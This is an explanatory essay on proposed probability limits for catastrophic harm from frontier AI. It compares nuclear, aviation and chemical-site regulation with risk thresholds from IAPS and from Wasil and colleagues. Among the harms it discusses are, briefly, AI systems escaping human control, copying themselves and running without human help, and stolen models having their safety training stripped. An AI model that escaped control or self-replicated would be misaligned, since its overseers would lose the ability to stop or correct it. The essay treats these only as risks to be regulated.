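# Proposed numeric limits on catastrophic risk from frontier AI

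## What a numeric limit on risk says, and the nuclear and aviation examples

A numeric limit on risk is a maximum probability for harm of a given severity. For instance, under the figure UK nuclear inspectors use, accidents at a nuclear site should give no member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation, shipping and spaceflight have used such limits for decades. Several researchers have now proposed them for the most capable AI systems, ranging from 1 in 1,000 for some social harms to 1 in a billion per year for human extinction. All of these proposals try to set how likely a catastrophe may be before a company has to add safeguards or stop.

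*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the UK government's definition of frontier AI, which is general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models. The systems that meet this definition change as AI advances, and later models have overtaken all the paper's 2024 examples (GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra). The harms it considers include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists acquiring biological weapons with an AI system's help and, more speculatively, AI systems escaping human control. In this debate, "catastrophe" usually means roughly a single event that kills at least 1,000 people or does comparable damage. Other fields use the word differently (in aviation, two deaths are enough), so a limit on "catastrophe" means little without a definition.

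### The parts of a limit

An estimate of risk has three components: a probability, the event it applies to, and the severity of the consequences. "One in a million" gives only the first, so it is not yet a limit. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) made this point in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), a guide for the general public. In a template for AI from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Even with X and Y filled in, much of the limit remains unspecified.

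A numeric limit alone leaves open how many routes to harm it covers. US rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The rules later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. As Koessler and colleagues note, the overall level hardly changed, since the three earlier limits added up to 90 in a million. But anyone who compared only the 30 with the 100 would think the rules had become about three times laxer.

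The period also matters. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might fit the business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so a one-year period would leave that harm out. They also think the limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because AI companies sell their services worldwide.

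A limit can apply to one model, to everything a company runs, or to the whole industry. If ten companies are each allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the industry is allowed about 1 in 1,000. A limit also needs a rule on causation. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal "but for" test, under which a harm counts only if it would not have happened without the model, and suggest also restricting the limit to direct effects. This would include harm by a malicious user but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

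For harms that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, a limit can apply either to total risk or to marginal risk, which is the risk the AI system adds above some baseline. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk in these cases, measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline is hard to choose. It could be the world without AI, with today's AI, or with the models that competitors are about to release. If it were the last, every company could justify a reckless release on the ground that the others will be reckless too.

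Finally, a limit can apply to the risk before safeguards or to the residual risk, which is what remains once they are in place. Nuclear regulators consider both. Under *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), the rulebook for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), operators first work out what a fault would do with no protection, to see which faults need the closest analysis. The limits on deaths come later and apply to the residual risk, which includes the chance that safety systems fail.

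### Individual risk, societal risk and expected harm

Regulators usually write limits on the risk of death in one of two forms. Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills a given person. It makes sense only for people exposed to the activity. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average risk of death would be meaningless because the risk falls on people who hang-glide. Societal risk is the yearly frequency of single events that kill many people.

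Most people would want stricter control of an industry that could kill many people at once, even if its individual risk and expected harm were no higher than another industry's. Suppose that two industries each expose 10 million people. The first kills one person each year in small accidents. The second has one accident every 1,000 years on average, and it kills 1,000 people. In both cases, individual risk is one in 10 million per year, and expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, is one death per year. HSE thought it reasonable to want stricter control of the second industry, because a large accident usually does harm beyond the deaths. It can ruin land, disrupt a region and raise questions of public accountability that scattered accidents do not.

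An F-N curve plots a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the frequency, F, of events that kill N or more people on the vertical axis. HSE reports that chemical accidents with 100 or more deaths happened about once every four years worldwide, which gives a point at N = 100 and F = 0.25 per year. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and require an industry's whole curve to stay below it. If the line drops tenfold in frequency for every tenfold rise in deaths, large and small accidents get roughly equal weight in expected deaths. A steeper line is stricter on large accidents. National limits on the frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people differ by orders of magnitude.

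Expected harm is appealing because it is a single figure. HSE called a cost multiplied by its probability "detriment", and considered adding up the human, monetary and political costs of every possible accident into one total for society to weigh against the benefits of nuclear power. It thought such a total would be very useful but that nobody could yet calculate it. It also wanted a full table of outcomes alongside any such total. That seems right, since one expected death per year could describe either of the two industries above.

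### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood of harm. Most of the thresholds AI developers already have are capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards, with no probability of harm attached. An example would be the ability to give workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are their policies on how they test for severe risks and respond to them. Lawmakers have also used compute thresholds, which are based only on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk".

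Koessler and colleagues describe a trade-off between how easily a quantity can be measured and how closely it tracks harm. Training compute is easy to measure, and to forecast before training starts, but it is a very poor guide to harm. Capabilities are a better guide, and developers can test for them, but the harm from a capable model also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what means they have and how well society has prepared. Risk is in principle the right thing to limit because it concerns the harm itself, but they consider estimates of it still highly unreliable.

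A risk model links an AI's abilities to harm by setting out the steps from hazard to harm, with a probability for each. For a biological attack, the steps might be forming the idea, obtaining the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. Multiplying the probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it, gives an estimate to compare with the limit. Nuclear and aviation engineers do much the same with chains of component failures, though they have far more data on how often the components fail.

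### Nuclear power: from tolerable to acceptable

In the UK, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per year (1 in 10,000) and "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶ per year (1 in a million). HSE based the upper level on the risks that workers accepted. The highest risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 per year, though fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots ran more. Members of the public had not chosen the risk, so HSE judged that their maximum should be at least ten times lower. The result, 1 in 10,000, happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For the lower level, HSE looked for a risthat does not make people change their behaviour and settled on 1 in a million, about the chance of being electrocuted at home.

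HSE based the levels on comparison with risks that people already live with, and on a factor of ten that it asserted without deriving. It was open about this, and wrote that weighing the benefits of nuclear power against the risks was a matter for Parliament and the public. It published its reasoning to help them do so.

HSE called a risk between the two levels "tolerable", as distinct from acceptable. People put up with it for the sake of a benefit, on condition that someone keeps working to reduce it. The operator must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The closer the risk is to the upper level, the more the operator must be prepared to spend on a given reduction. An operator whose plant has a risk of 1 in 20,000 has met the upper limit but may still be breaking the law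 if it has not made a reasonably practicable improvement.

ONR's current rulebook keeps these figures as targets. The risk of death to any person off the site, from all potential accidents on the whole site, has targets of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ per year. Koessler and colleagues quote the figures as "per plant-year", which would give a site with four reactors four allowances instead of the one it gets under ONR's wording. ONR also has a societal risk target that accidents killing 100 or more people, at once or eventually, should have a total frequency below 10⁻⁵ per year for the site, with 10⁻⁷ as the objective.

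Most of ONR's targets are not mandatory, and inspectors use them as an aid to judgement. ONR warns inspectors against arguing over whether refining the data could bring an estimate just under a target, because a small revision to a calculation does not make an unsafe plant safe.

HSE based its societal limit on large risks that Britain already tolerated, so the limit depended heavily on whose activities it counted. It found two good examples. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 per year. At Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants on the Thames, safety improvements had cut the estimated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE concluded that society would tolerate at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major disaster per year, and could reasonably demand a lower risk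 where it had a choice, as with nuclear power.

But any reactor in the country could be the source of a nuclear disaster, so the risk that matters to society is the total from all of them. The 1988 edition therefore set a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 HSE had moved to limiting each plant instead. This seemed more practical because nobody knew how safe future designs would be, and competing utilities would propose stations one at a time, with the government deciding on each separately. Under per-plant limits, however, the national total grows with the number of plants. Twenty sites, each exactly at ONR's upper level of 10⁻⁵, add up to 1 in 5,000 per year, the same as the Canvey Island figure.

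The United States instead tied its limits to the risks people face anyway. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement on safety goals in 1983. Its own advisory committee, two industry bodies and a reactor company had made earlier proposals, according to an NRC history. A later NRC staff paper restates the two ratios in the goals. For an average individual near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The first goal applies within one mile of the plant and the second within 50 miles, according to Koessler and colleagues.

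A ratio of this kind must be multiplied by a baseline risk to give a probability. HSE put the general chance of contracting a fatal cancer in Britain at 1 in 300 per year, and 0.1% of that would be about 1 in 300,000 per year. The permitted risk from the plant would fall if other cancers became rarer, even with no change to the plant.

The best-known US figure is a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or less than one damaged core in 10,000 years of operating one reactor. Core damage is a step towards harm but need not kill anyone, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of safety rules across industries, Behrens and Özcan report this figure and a second one, 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for a large radioactive release. A reactor right at the first limit could meet the second only if at most one in a hundred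 core-damage accidents led to a large release. Behrens and Özcan write that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate that they meet these figures. That is probably too strong, at least for the goals behind the figures, because the NRC's staff paper describes the policy statement as "not a regulation", though one that influenced regulatory decisions.

### Aviation: one in a billion per flight-hour

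The most quoted number comes from aviation. US law requires that any catastrophic failure condition in a large airliner's systems be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft makers, interprets this as a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight-hour. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limits are looser for less severe conditions, at 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" ones and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones.

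The number dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, and the British Civil Aviation Authority built it down from the accident rate of the time in a few steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. The authority roughly estimated that 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. Such accidents should therefore be rarer than 10⁻⁷ per hour.
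3. Checking that every hazard on an aircraft added up to less than 10⁻⁷ proved onerous and somewhat impractical. So the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ divided by 100, or 10⁻⁹.

The limit applies to each failure condition separately. The implied figure for the aircraft's systems as a whole is 100 times higher, and the figure for accidents from all causes was 1,000 times higher. The 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 was a convenient assumption, and the FAA does not defend either as a measurement. It has kept the numbers because aircraft designed under this approach have been acceptably safe in service. That is a good reason to keep them, but it depends on decades of flight experience.

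The agency also qualifies the number in ways that people who borrow it tend to omit. The figures are not accident rates that the FAA aims for or expects, and they do not cover sabotage. The FAA does not think anyone can yet put probabilities on pilots' errors. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough for approval. As a rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If experience shows that a failure condition can occur, a low calculated probability does not make the design acceptable.

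### Converting hours into years

A billion hours is about 114,155 years (10⁹ divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). An aircraft that never landed would therefore suffer a given catastrophic failure, at the limit, once in 114,155 years on average. Real fleets accumulate hours much faster than that. Take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, and suppose that the failure conditions sit exactly at the limit:

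| Exposure | Flight-hours | Expected catastrophic failures, one condition | Expected catastrophic failures, 100 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft, one year | 3,000 | 0.000003 | 0.0003 |
| Whole fleet, one year | 3 million | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Whole fleet, 30 years | 90 million | 0.09 | 9 |

For the whole fleet, the same "one in a billion" works out to a 1 in 333 chance per year for a single failure condition, and about one accident every three years for all hundred together. The 0.09 in the bottom row fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", a condition that nobody expects to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of the type.

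Comparisons between industries go wrong just as easily. Set side by side, 10⁻⁹ for aircraft looks 100,000 times stricter than 10⁻⁴ for core damage. Per year of continuous operation, the aircraft figure becomes 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ for one failure condition, about 11 times stricter than the reactor figure. For all hundred conditions it is 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, and now the aircraft limit is the looser of the two by a factor of nearly nine. (The harms differ as well, of course.)

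The choice of unit would matter even more for AI, because a company can run many copies of one model at once. A million copies running around the clock accumulate 8.76 billion hours in a year. A limit of one catastrophe per billion hours for each copy would therefore allow nearly nine catastrophes a year in total, while a limit of one in a billion per year for all the copies together would allow one catastrophe in a billion years.

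## The 2024 proposal to apply limits for accidents killing 1,000 people

In March 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed that AI companies take their risk thresholds from the societal risk limits that governments already use for chemical plants and similar sites. Their review, *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee et al., 2024), compared Anthropic's first safety framework with guidance that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had published in October 2023. The department wanted companies to describe the thresholds that would trigger particular precautions and to "operationalise" them, which the researchers took to mean making them clear enough for people to tell reliably when a model has crossed one. They called Anthropic's framework a "compelling and brave first step" but did not think its thresholds were that clear, and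 they proposed numbers to try to fix this.

### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), adapted from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each higher level has stricter rules on how the company stores a model and who may use it. Anthropic put its models of the time at ASL-2, the level for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with a world that had search engines and textbooks but no language models. Early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help would also be enough. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but its "early guess" was that a model would belong there if AI had become the primary source of national security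 risk in a major area, such as biological weapons.

Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues treated this as 1,000 or more deaths, which let them look up limits in other industries. Anthropic attached no probability to any level of the framework, which it has since revised. Two experts could therefore agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it increases the risk "substantially".

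### Where the numbers come from

The limits came from a 2016 survey, *Paper Study on Risk Tolerance*, that Flamberg and colleagues carried out for the US Department of Transportation to help pipeline companies decide how much risk to tolerate. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took from it a range of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰ per year for regulators' maximum limits on events that kill 1,000 or more people. Regulators often set a second, "broadly acceptable" level about 100 times lower. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested that a company choose its ASL-4 threshold from the maximum range and set its ASL-3 threshold 100 times lower, which would put the ASL-3 threshold between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹² per year.

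The web summary of IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* has slightly different wording, which puts ASL-4 in the "maximum" range and ASL-3 in the "broadly acceptable" range. This is a worse rule because the two ranges overlap. The "broadly acceptable" range runs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², so a company could set ASL-4 at 10⁻⁹ and ASL-3 at 10⁻⁷ and have its levels in the wrong order.

Even with the better wording, the strictest limit is a million times lower than the loosest, so most of the decision remains open. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted a government body or an industry association to choose the limit eventually. The loosest, 10⁻⁴, came from HSE, the UK safety regulator, in 1991. They note that HSE later revised it to 10⁻⁵, though the International Maritime Organization still uses 10⁻⁴ for some purposes. The strictest is a Czech limit for hazardous facilities, equivalent to one such accident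 in 10 billion years. They cite a warning that it may be unrealistic for many of those facilities.

HSE's revision was mostly a change of scale, though it looks like a tenfold tightening. *General Knowledge* (Rose, Flamberg and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides on the same survey, gives the history. The 1991 limit came from the Canvey Island plants and allowed an accident with 500 or more deaths once in 5,000 years for several facilities together. In 2001 HSE wanted a limit for a single site, so it kept the frequency and divided the deaths by ten. In 2008 it set separate limits for one site and for several, and the limit for several works out at the old 10⁻⁴.

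The table converts some of these limits to limits for accidents killing 1,000 people by extending each one along a straight line on the F-N graph, where both axes are logarithmic. The line has a slope of −1 in every row except Rio de Janeiro's, where it is −1.5. A slope of −1 means that the permitted frequency falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths.

| Limit | Applies to | Maximum frequency as the regulator set it | Equivalent per year at 1,000 deaths |
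|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1976 | One site | 10 or more deaths, once in 10,000 years | 10⁻⁶ |
| UK, 1991 | Several sites | 500 or more deaths, once in 5,000 years | 10⁻⁴ |
| UK, 2001 | One site | 50 or more deaths, once in 5,000 years | 10⁻⁵ |
| UK, 2008 | Several sites | 50 or more deaths, once in 500 years | 10⁻⁴ |
| São Paulo | One site | 10 or more deaths, once in 10,000 years | 10⁻⁶ |
| Rio de Janeiro | One site | 100 or more deaths, once in 100,000 years | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

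This matters for AI because the IAPS thresholds apply to each model. If a model is like a single chemical site, the matching UK figure is 10⁻⁵, and 10⁻⁴ would be the allowance for a group of models, perhaps all of one company's. It isn't obvious which comparison is right, but the choice changes the limit tenfold. The regulators in the table each started from a point between 10 and 500 deaths, not 1,000, and drew a line from it.

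Most other countries in the survey took the British or Dutch limits and changed them slightly, according to Rose and colleagues, so the range does not reflect independent national judgements. Numeric limits were less common among companies than among regulators. Of the 24 pipeline operators that answered the survey, 9 had defined an unacceptable level of risk, and some of those used a scoring system without probabilities.

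HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 account of how the regulator makes decisions, includes the single-site version of the limit but warns that it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. AI misuse seems to differ from a chemical plant accident at least as much as a burst dam does, so the limit may not be valid for it either.

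### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

The IAPS thresholds apply to risk before safeguards. If a company sets its ASL-4 threshold at 10⁻⁴ per year, any model whose risk without safeguards is higher becomes an ASL-4 model, and the company must give it ASL-4 protections. The threshold doesn't limit the risk that remains after those protections are in place.

Suppose that ASL-4 protections prevent nine out of ten catastrophes. They would cut one model's risk from 10⁻³ per year to 10⁻⁴, and another's from 10⁻² to 10⁻³. Both models would have the required protections, but the second model's risk would still be ten times the threshold that triggered them. To rule out that outcome, a company would need a separate limit on residual risk. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommend that companies keep adding safeguards until risk falls below a level fixed in advance, but they give no probability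 for that level. Their example of a target is a negative result on tests for dangerous capabilities.

Leaving safeguards out of the trigger makes sense because a company could otherwise argue that its safeguards keep the risk low, and that the model therefore never reaches the level that requires them. Anthropic had already designed ASL-3 this way. It based the level on a model's underlying knowledge and abilities because someone who stole the model could probably remove its safety training for less than 1% of what the model cost to train.

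But the number comes from limits on residual risk. Ministers judged the danger at Canvey Island just tolerable "after improvements", in HSE's words. The UK figure is a judgement about how much risk society will tolerate after operators have done their safety work, while the IAPS proposal uses the same figure to decide when that work must start. The proposal is more cautious in that a model can need ASL-4 protections even if they would easily bring its risk far below 10⁻⁴. However, it sets no limit on the risk that remains once those protections are in place, whereas HSE's limit applies to the finished plant.

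The reviewers also wanted a separate threshold for each kind of harm, such as biological and cyber misuse. Separate thresholds are easier to test, but they don't cap the combined risk. If the threshold were 1 in 10,000 per year for each of five kinds of harm, a model could have a combined risk of nearly 5 in 10,000 per year without reaching ASL-4.

### Absolute and relative limits

Anthropic's tentative test for ASL-4 compared the risk from AI with the risk from everything else. Anderson-Samways and colleagues read its phrase "primary source of risk" to mean that AI would have to add as much risk as existed without it. They cited an estimate that the yearly risk of a non-AI biological disaster killing more than 1,000 people is above 1%. On that reading, a model would not reach ASL-4 until AI added about 10⁻² per year to that risk, which is 100 times the loosest limit in their range.

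They preferred an absolute limit on added risk, such as a 0.01% (10⁻⁴) chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. They argued that nobody knows the baseline well, so under a relative limit an unscrupulous company could claim a very high baseline and add a lot of risk without exceeding it. They also argued that the baseline moves. If biotechnology pushed the non-AI risk up to 10% per year, AI could add almost another 10% before it triggered ASL-4. If better defences reduced the non-AI risk, a model could reach ASL-4 with no change in the risk from AI.

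The 2024 proposal is right that the baseline is uncertain. Its source, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), counted 18 cases in which states used, or may have used, biological weapons between 1915 and 2000, which is about a 20% chance per year. It halved this to 10% because many of the cases happened during rare wars between great powers. It then assumed a 1% yearly chance of a "disaster" with thousands to tens of thousands of deaths, and based the severity on cases such as a Japanese attack in China that started an outbreak and killed an estimated 30,000 people. Most of the 18 cases predate the Biological Weapons Convention, and the paper calls the true rate of attacks "highly uncertain".

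The 1% figure is also for warfare between states, whereas Anthropic expected AI to help non-state attackers first. For terrorism with biological or chemical weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a statistical pattern in which attacks with more than 1,000 casualties are about 30 times rarer than attacks that kill one person. They assume about one attack per year, which would make the probability of a large attack roughly 3% per year. The paper therefore supports a baseline of either 1% or 3%, depending on the attacker and the method.

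An absolute limit would avoid this problem if assessors could observe the added risk directly. If they have to subtract the baseline from the total risk instead, a baseline of 1% would require them to distinguish a total of 1.00% from one of 1.01%, which is impossible when estimates of the baseline differ threefold.

The alternative is to build up the added risk from scenarios. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, experts estimate how far an AI system with given abilities would change each number in a risk model, such as how many people attempt an attack and how likely they are to succeed at each step. This is a more sensible approach, but the baseline comes back in. Suppose that the experts conclude that a model would make successful biological attacks 10% more frequent:

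- With a baseline of 3% per year, the model adds 0.3 percentage points, which is 30 times the absolute limit of 0.01.
- With a baseline of 1%, it adds 0.1 percentage points, still 10 times the limit.
- With a baseline of 0.05%, it adds 0.005 percentage points, which is within the limit.

In this case, the absolute limit can't be applied without the baseline, whereas a relative limit would need only the 10% figure. A company can still choose the baseline estimate that suits it, but it would have to argue the opposite, that the world without AI is very safe.

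The problem mostly disappears for harms that could hardly happen without AI, such as an AI system escaping human control, because the baseline is close to zero and added risk nearly equals total risk. Anderson-Samways and colleagues define their example as a catastrophe that "would not have been possible" without AI. Taken literally, this definition excludes attacks that were already possible but that AI makes more likely, which are a large part of the misuse risk they were writing about.

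The argument about moving baselines is stronger. Added deaths harm people regardless of how many die from other causes, and an absolute limit avoids the strange result of letting AI companies add more risk because the world has become more dangerous for other reasons. However, a model can also cross an absolute threshold without changing. If it makes attacks 10% more frequent and the baseline rises from 1% to 10%, the risk it adds rises from 0.1 to 1 percentage point. That seems right, since the same model now does more harm. The argument therefore gives a strong reason for society to limit absolute risk, but absolute limits do little to solve the problem of uncertain baselines.

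Added risk is also hardest to estimate for the most capable models, which matter most. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, based on human experts' estimates for several levels of AI capability. As capability rose, the experts gave more weight to extreme values because they were being asked about abilities that no one had yet observed. Language models simulating experts did not show this pattern, so an assessor who used them in place of people could be overconfident.

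### From 1,000 deaths to one million

A limit for accidents killing 1,000 people doesn't specify an acceptable probability for much larger catastrophes. This matters especially for ASL-4, because Anthropic suggested that a system at that level could cause millions of deaths if deployed without safeguards. Anderson-Samways and colleagues said that the tolerance should be "proportionally lower" for 10,000, 100,000 and one million deaths. They proposed using F-N curves to set these limits but did not calculate them.

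Two of the things that define a limit line are its base point, as TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, calls it, and its slope. Take the loosest IAPS figure, 10⁻⁴ per year at 1,000 deaths, as the base point. One million deaths is 1,000 times as many. With a slope of −1 the permitted frequency is 1,000 times lower, or 10⁻⁷. With a slope of −2 it is 1,000² (one million) times lower, or 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying each frequency by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths per year from catastrophes of that size:

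| Deaths | Limit per year, slope −1 | Expected deaths per year | Limit per year, slope −2 | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 |

The ASL-3 thresholds would be 100 times lower again, at 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹² for one million deaths.

"Proportionally lower" most naturally means a slope of −1. A slope of −2 expresses extra aversion to large accidents, because society then tolerates only a thousandth as many expected deaths from accidents that kill one million people as from accidents that kill 1,000.

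Regulators have used both slopes. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended the 50-death limit with a slope of −1. It mentioned research that had questioned extra aversion to large accidents, and told inspectors of chemical sites to go by expected deaths instead. HSE's policy at the time was not to force sites to reduce a purely societal risk. The Dutch used −2 and applied their limit more strictly. Rose and colleagues comment that existing facilities can find it difficult to meet limits that strict. The Dutch slope comes from a 1978 proposal by the province of Groningen, which chose it on subjective grounds it did not explain.

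With either slope, the limit at one million deaths could easily be harder to meet than the limit at 1,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie model biological and chemical terrorism with a slope of −0.5, which means that attacks become only about three times rarer for each tenfold rise in deaths. Suppose that AI-assisted attacks followed the same pattern (nobody knows whether they would) and that a model's risk was exactly 10⁻⁴ per year at 1,000 deaths. Its risk of causing a million deaths would then be about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which is roughly 30 times the limit with a slope of −1 and 30,000 times the limit with a slope of −2. To meet even the looser of these limits, the model's risk at 1,000 deaths would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁶, far below the company's chosen limit of 10⁻⁴.

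Groningen's proposal had one more feature. Above 1,000 deaths the line simply stopped, and an accident of that size was unacceptable at any frequency.

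## A table of example limits for eight kinds of AI harm

Three months after the IAPS review, another group proposed limits on residual risk in *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to prove to a regulator, before they build or release a system, that certain risks stay below set limits. It gives example limits for eight kinds of harm, from 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons to 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock.

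### What a developer would have to prove

Under a capability threshold, a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and can usually go ahead if it finds none. Wasil and colleagues instead want "affirmative" evidence that the developer understands how its system works and has adequate safeguards. A developer whose tests were inconclusive would therefore fail to make its case, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

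Wasil and colleagues contrast this with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is voluntary and doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The framework does advise developers to stop work on a system that poses catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. Wasil and colleagues agree, but they want a regulator to judge whether a developer is managing the risks.

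The technical evidence could concern a model's outputs, its internal workings or the way the developer trained it. The most ambitious kind would come from a new method of building AI that provides mathematical guarantees. For example, an AI system could write a program along with a proof that the program meets its specification, and people could check the proof before running the program. Wasil and colleagues expect such a method might take more time or money than current ones. They think governments might have to require it, if someone finds one, for models above a certain capability level.

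A developer would also need evidence about its own organisation. It might have to show that outsiders could not easily steal its models and that it could respond quickly to an emergency. Wasil and colleagues suggest emergency plans that alert government officials as well as the company's leaders, and perhaps a "kill switch" that lets a government halt a dangerous experiment. Their example for assessing safety culture is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose assessors observe work at nuclear plants, interview and survey staff, and examine past decisions. An AI company might have to reach a certain score in a similar assessment. Some of this evidence is hard to convert into a probability. For example, a good safety culture should make a catastrophe less likely, but nobody knows by how much.

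### The eight limits

| Harm | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1 in 100,000 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 1 in 100,000 |
| Other major threats to national security | 1 in 100,000 |
| Widespread loss of control over AI | 1 in 100,000 |
| Misinformation | 1 in 10,000 |
| Discrimination | 1 in 10,000 |
| Concentration of power | 1 in 1,000 |
| Economic shock | 1 in 1,000 |

Wasil and colleagues call these figures illustrative and would leave the real limits to regulators. The table is still worth testing, because a regulator setting the real limits would run into the same problems.

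One of these is severity. Some AI systems already discriminate, so a 1 in 10,000 limit on discrimination makes sense only for a much larger event, and a regulator would have to define how large. Concentration of power needs a definition too. The 1 in 1,000 limit is probably far too strict if the term means that a few companies dominate the AI market, but if it means that a small group takes permanent control of a country, it is hard to see why the limit should be 100 times looser than the one for cyberattacks.

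### Where the figures might have come from

The paper cites two numeric precedents: the NRC's safety goals for nuclear plants and IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electronic safety systems. The figures in the table do not follow from either.

The paper mainly takes from nuclear regulation the idea that a regulator decides in advance how much risk is acceptable. The NRC limits the risk from a reactor to 0.1% of the comparable risk from other causes. Applying that ratio to the 1% yearly chance of a biological disaster that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed would give 1 in 100,000, which is the table's limit for biological weapons. The match is probably a coincidence. Their figures for terrorism imply a baseline of about 3%, which would triple the limit. For loss of control, the baseline is close to zero, so the ratio would permit almost no risk. The NRC's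 goals also concern the risk to people who live near a plant rather than the chance that a disaster happens somewhere.

IEC 61508 covers equipment such as a controller that opens a valve when a vessel gets too hot. Its example table sorts accidents by frequency, in six classes from "frequent" to "incredible", and by consequence, in four. Each combination then falls into a risk class from I (intolerable) to IV (negligible). In a common version with yearly frequencies, risks become intolerable at these points:

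| Consequence | Intolerable above, per year | Negligible below, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Several deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| One death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Major injuries | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The middle column contains the same three numbers as the limits in the AI table. The AI limits may have come from there, but the severities don't match, since an economic shock has the limit that the standard's example gives for major injuries. The middle column also marks the most risk that anyone should tolerate, whereas Wasil and colleagues describe their limits as "acceptable" levels of risk. The standard's example calls a risk just below the intolerable level "undesirable" and allows it only under the ALARP condition. A regulator that borrowed only the numbers would drop that condition.

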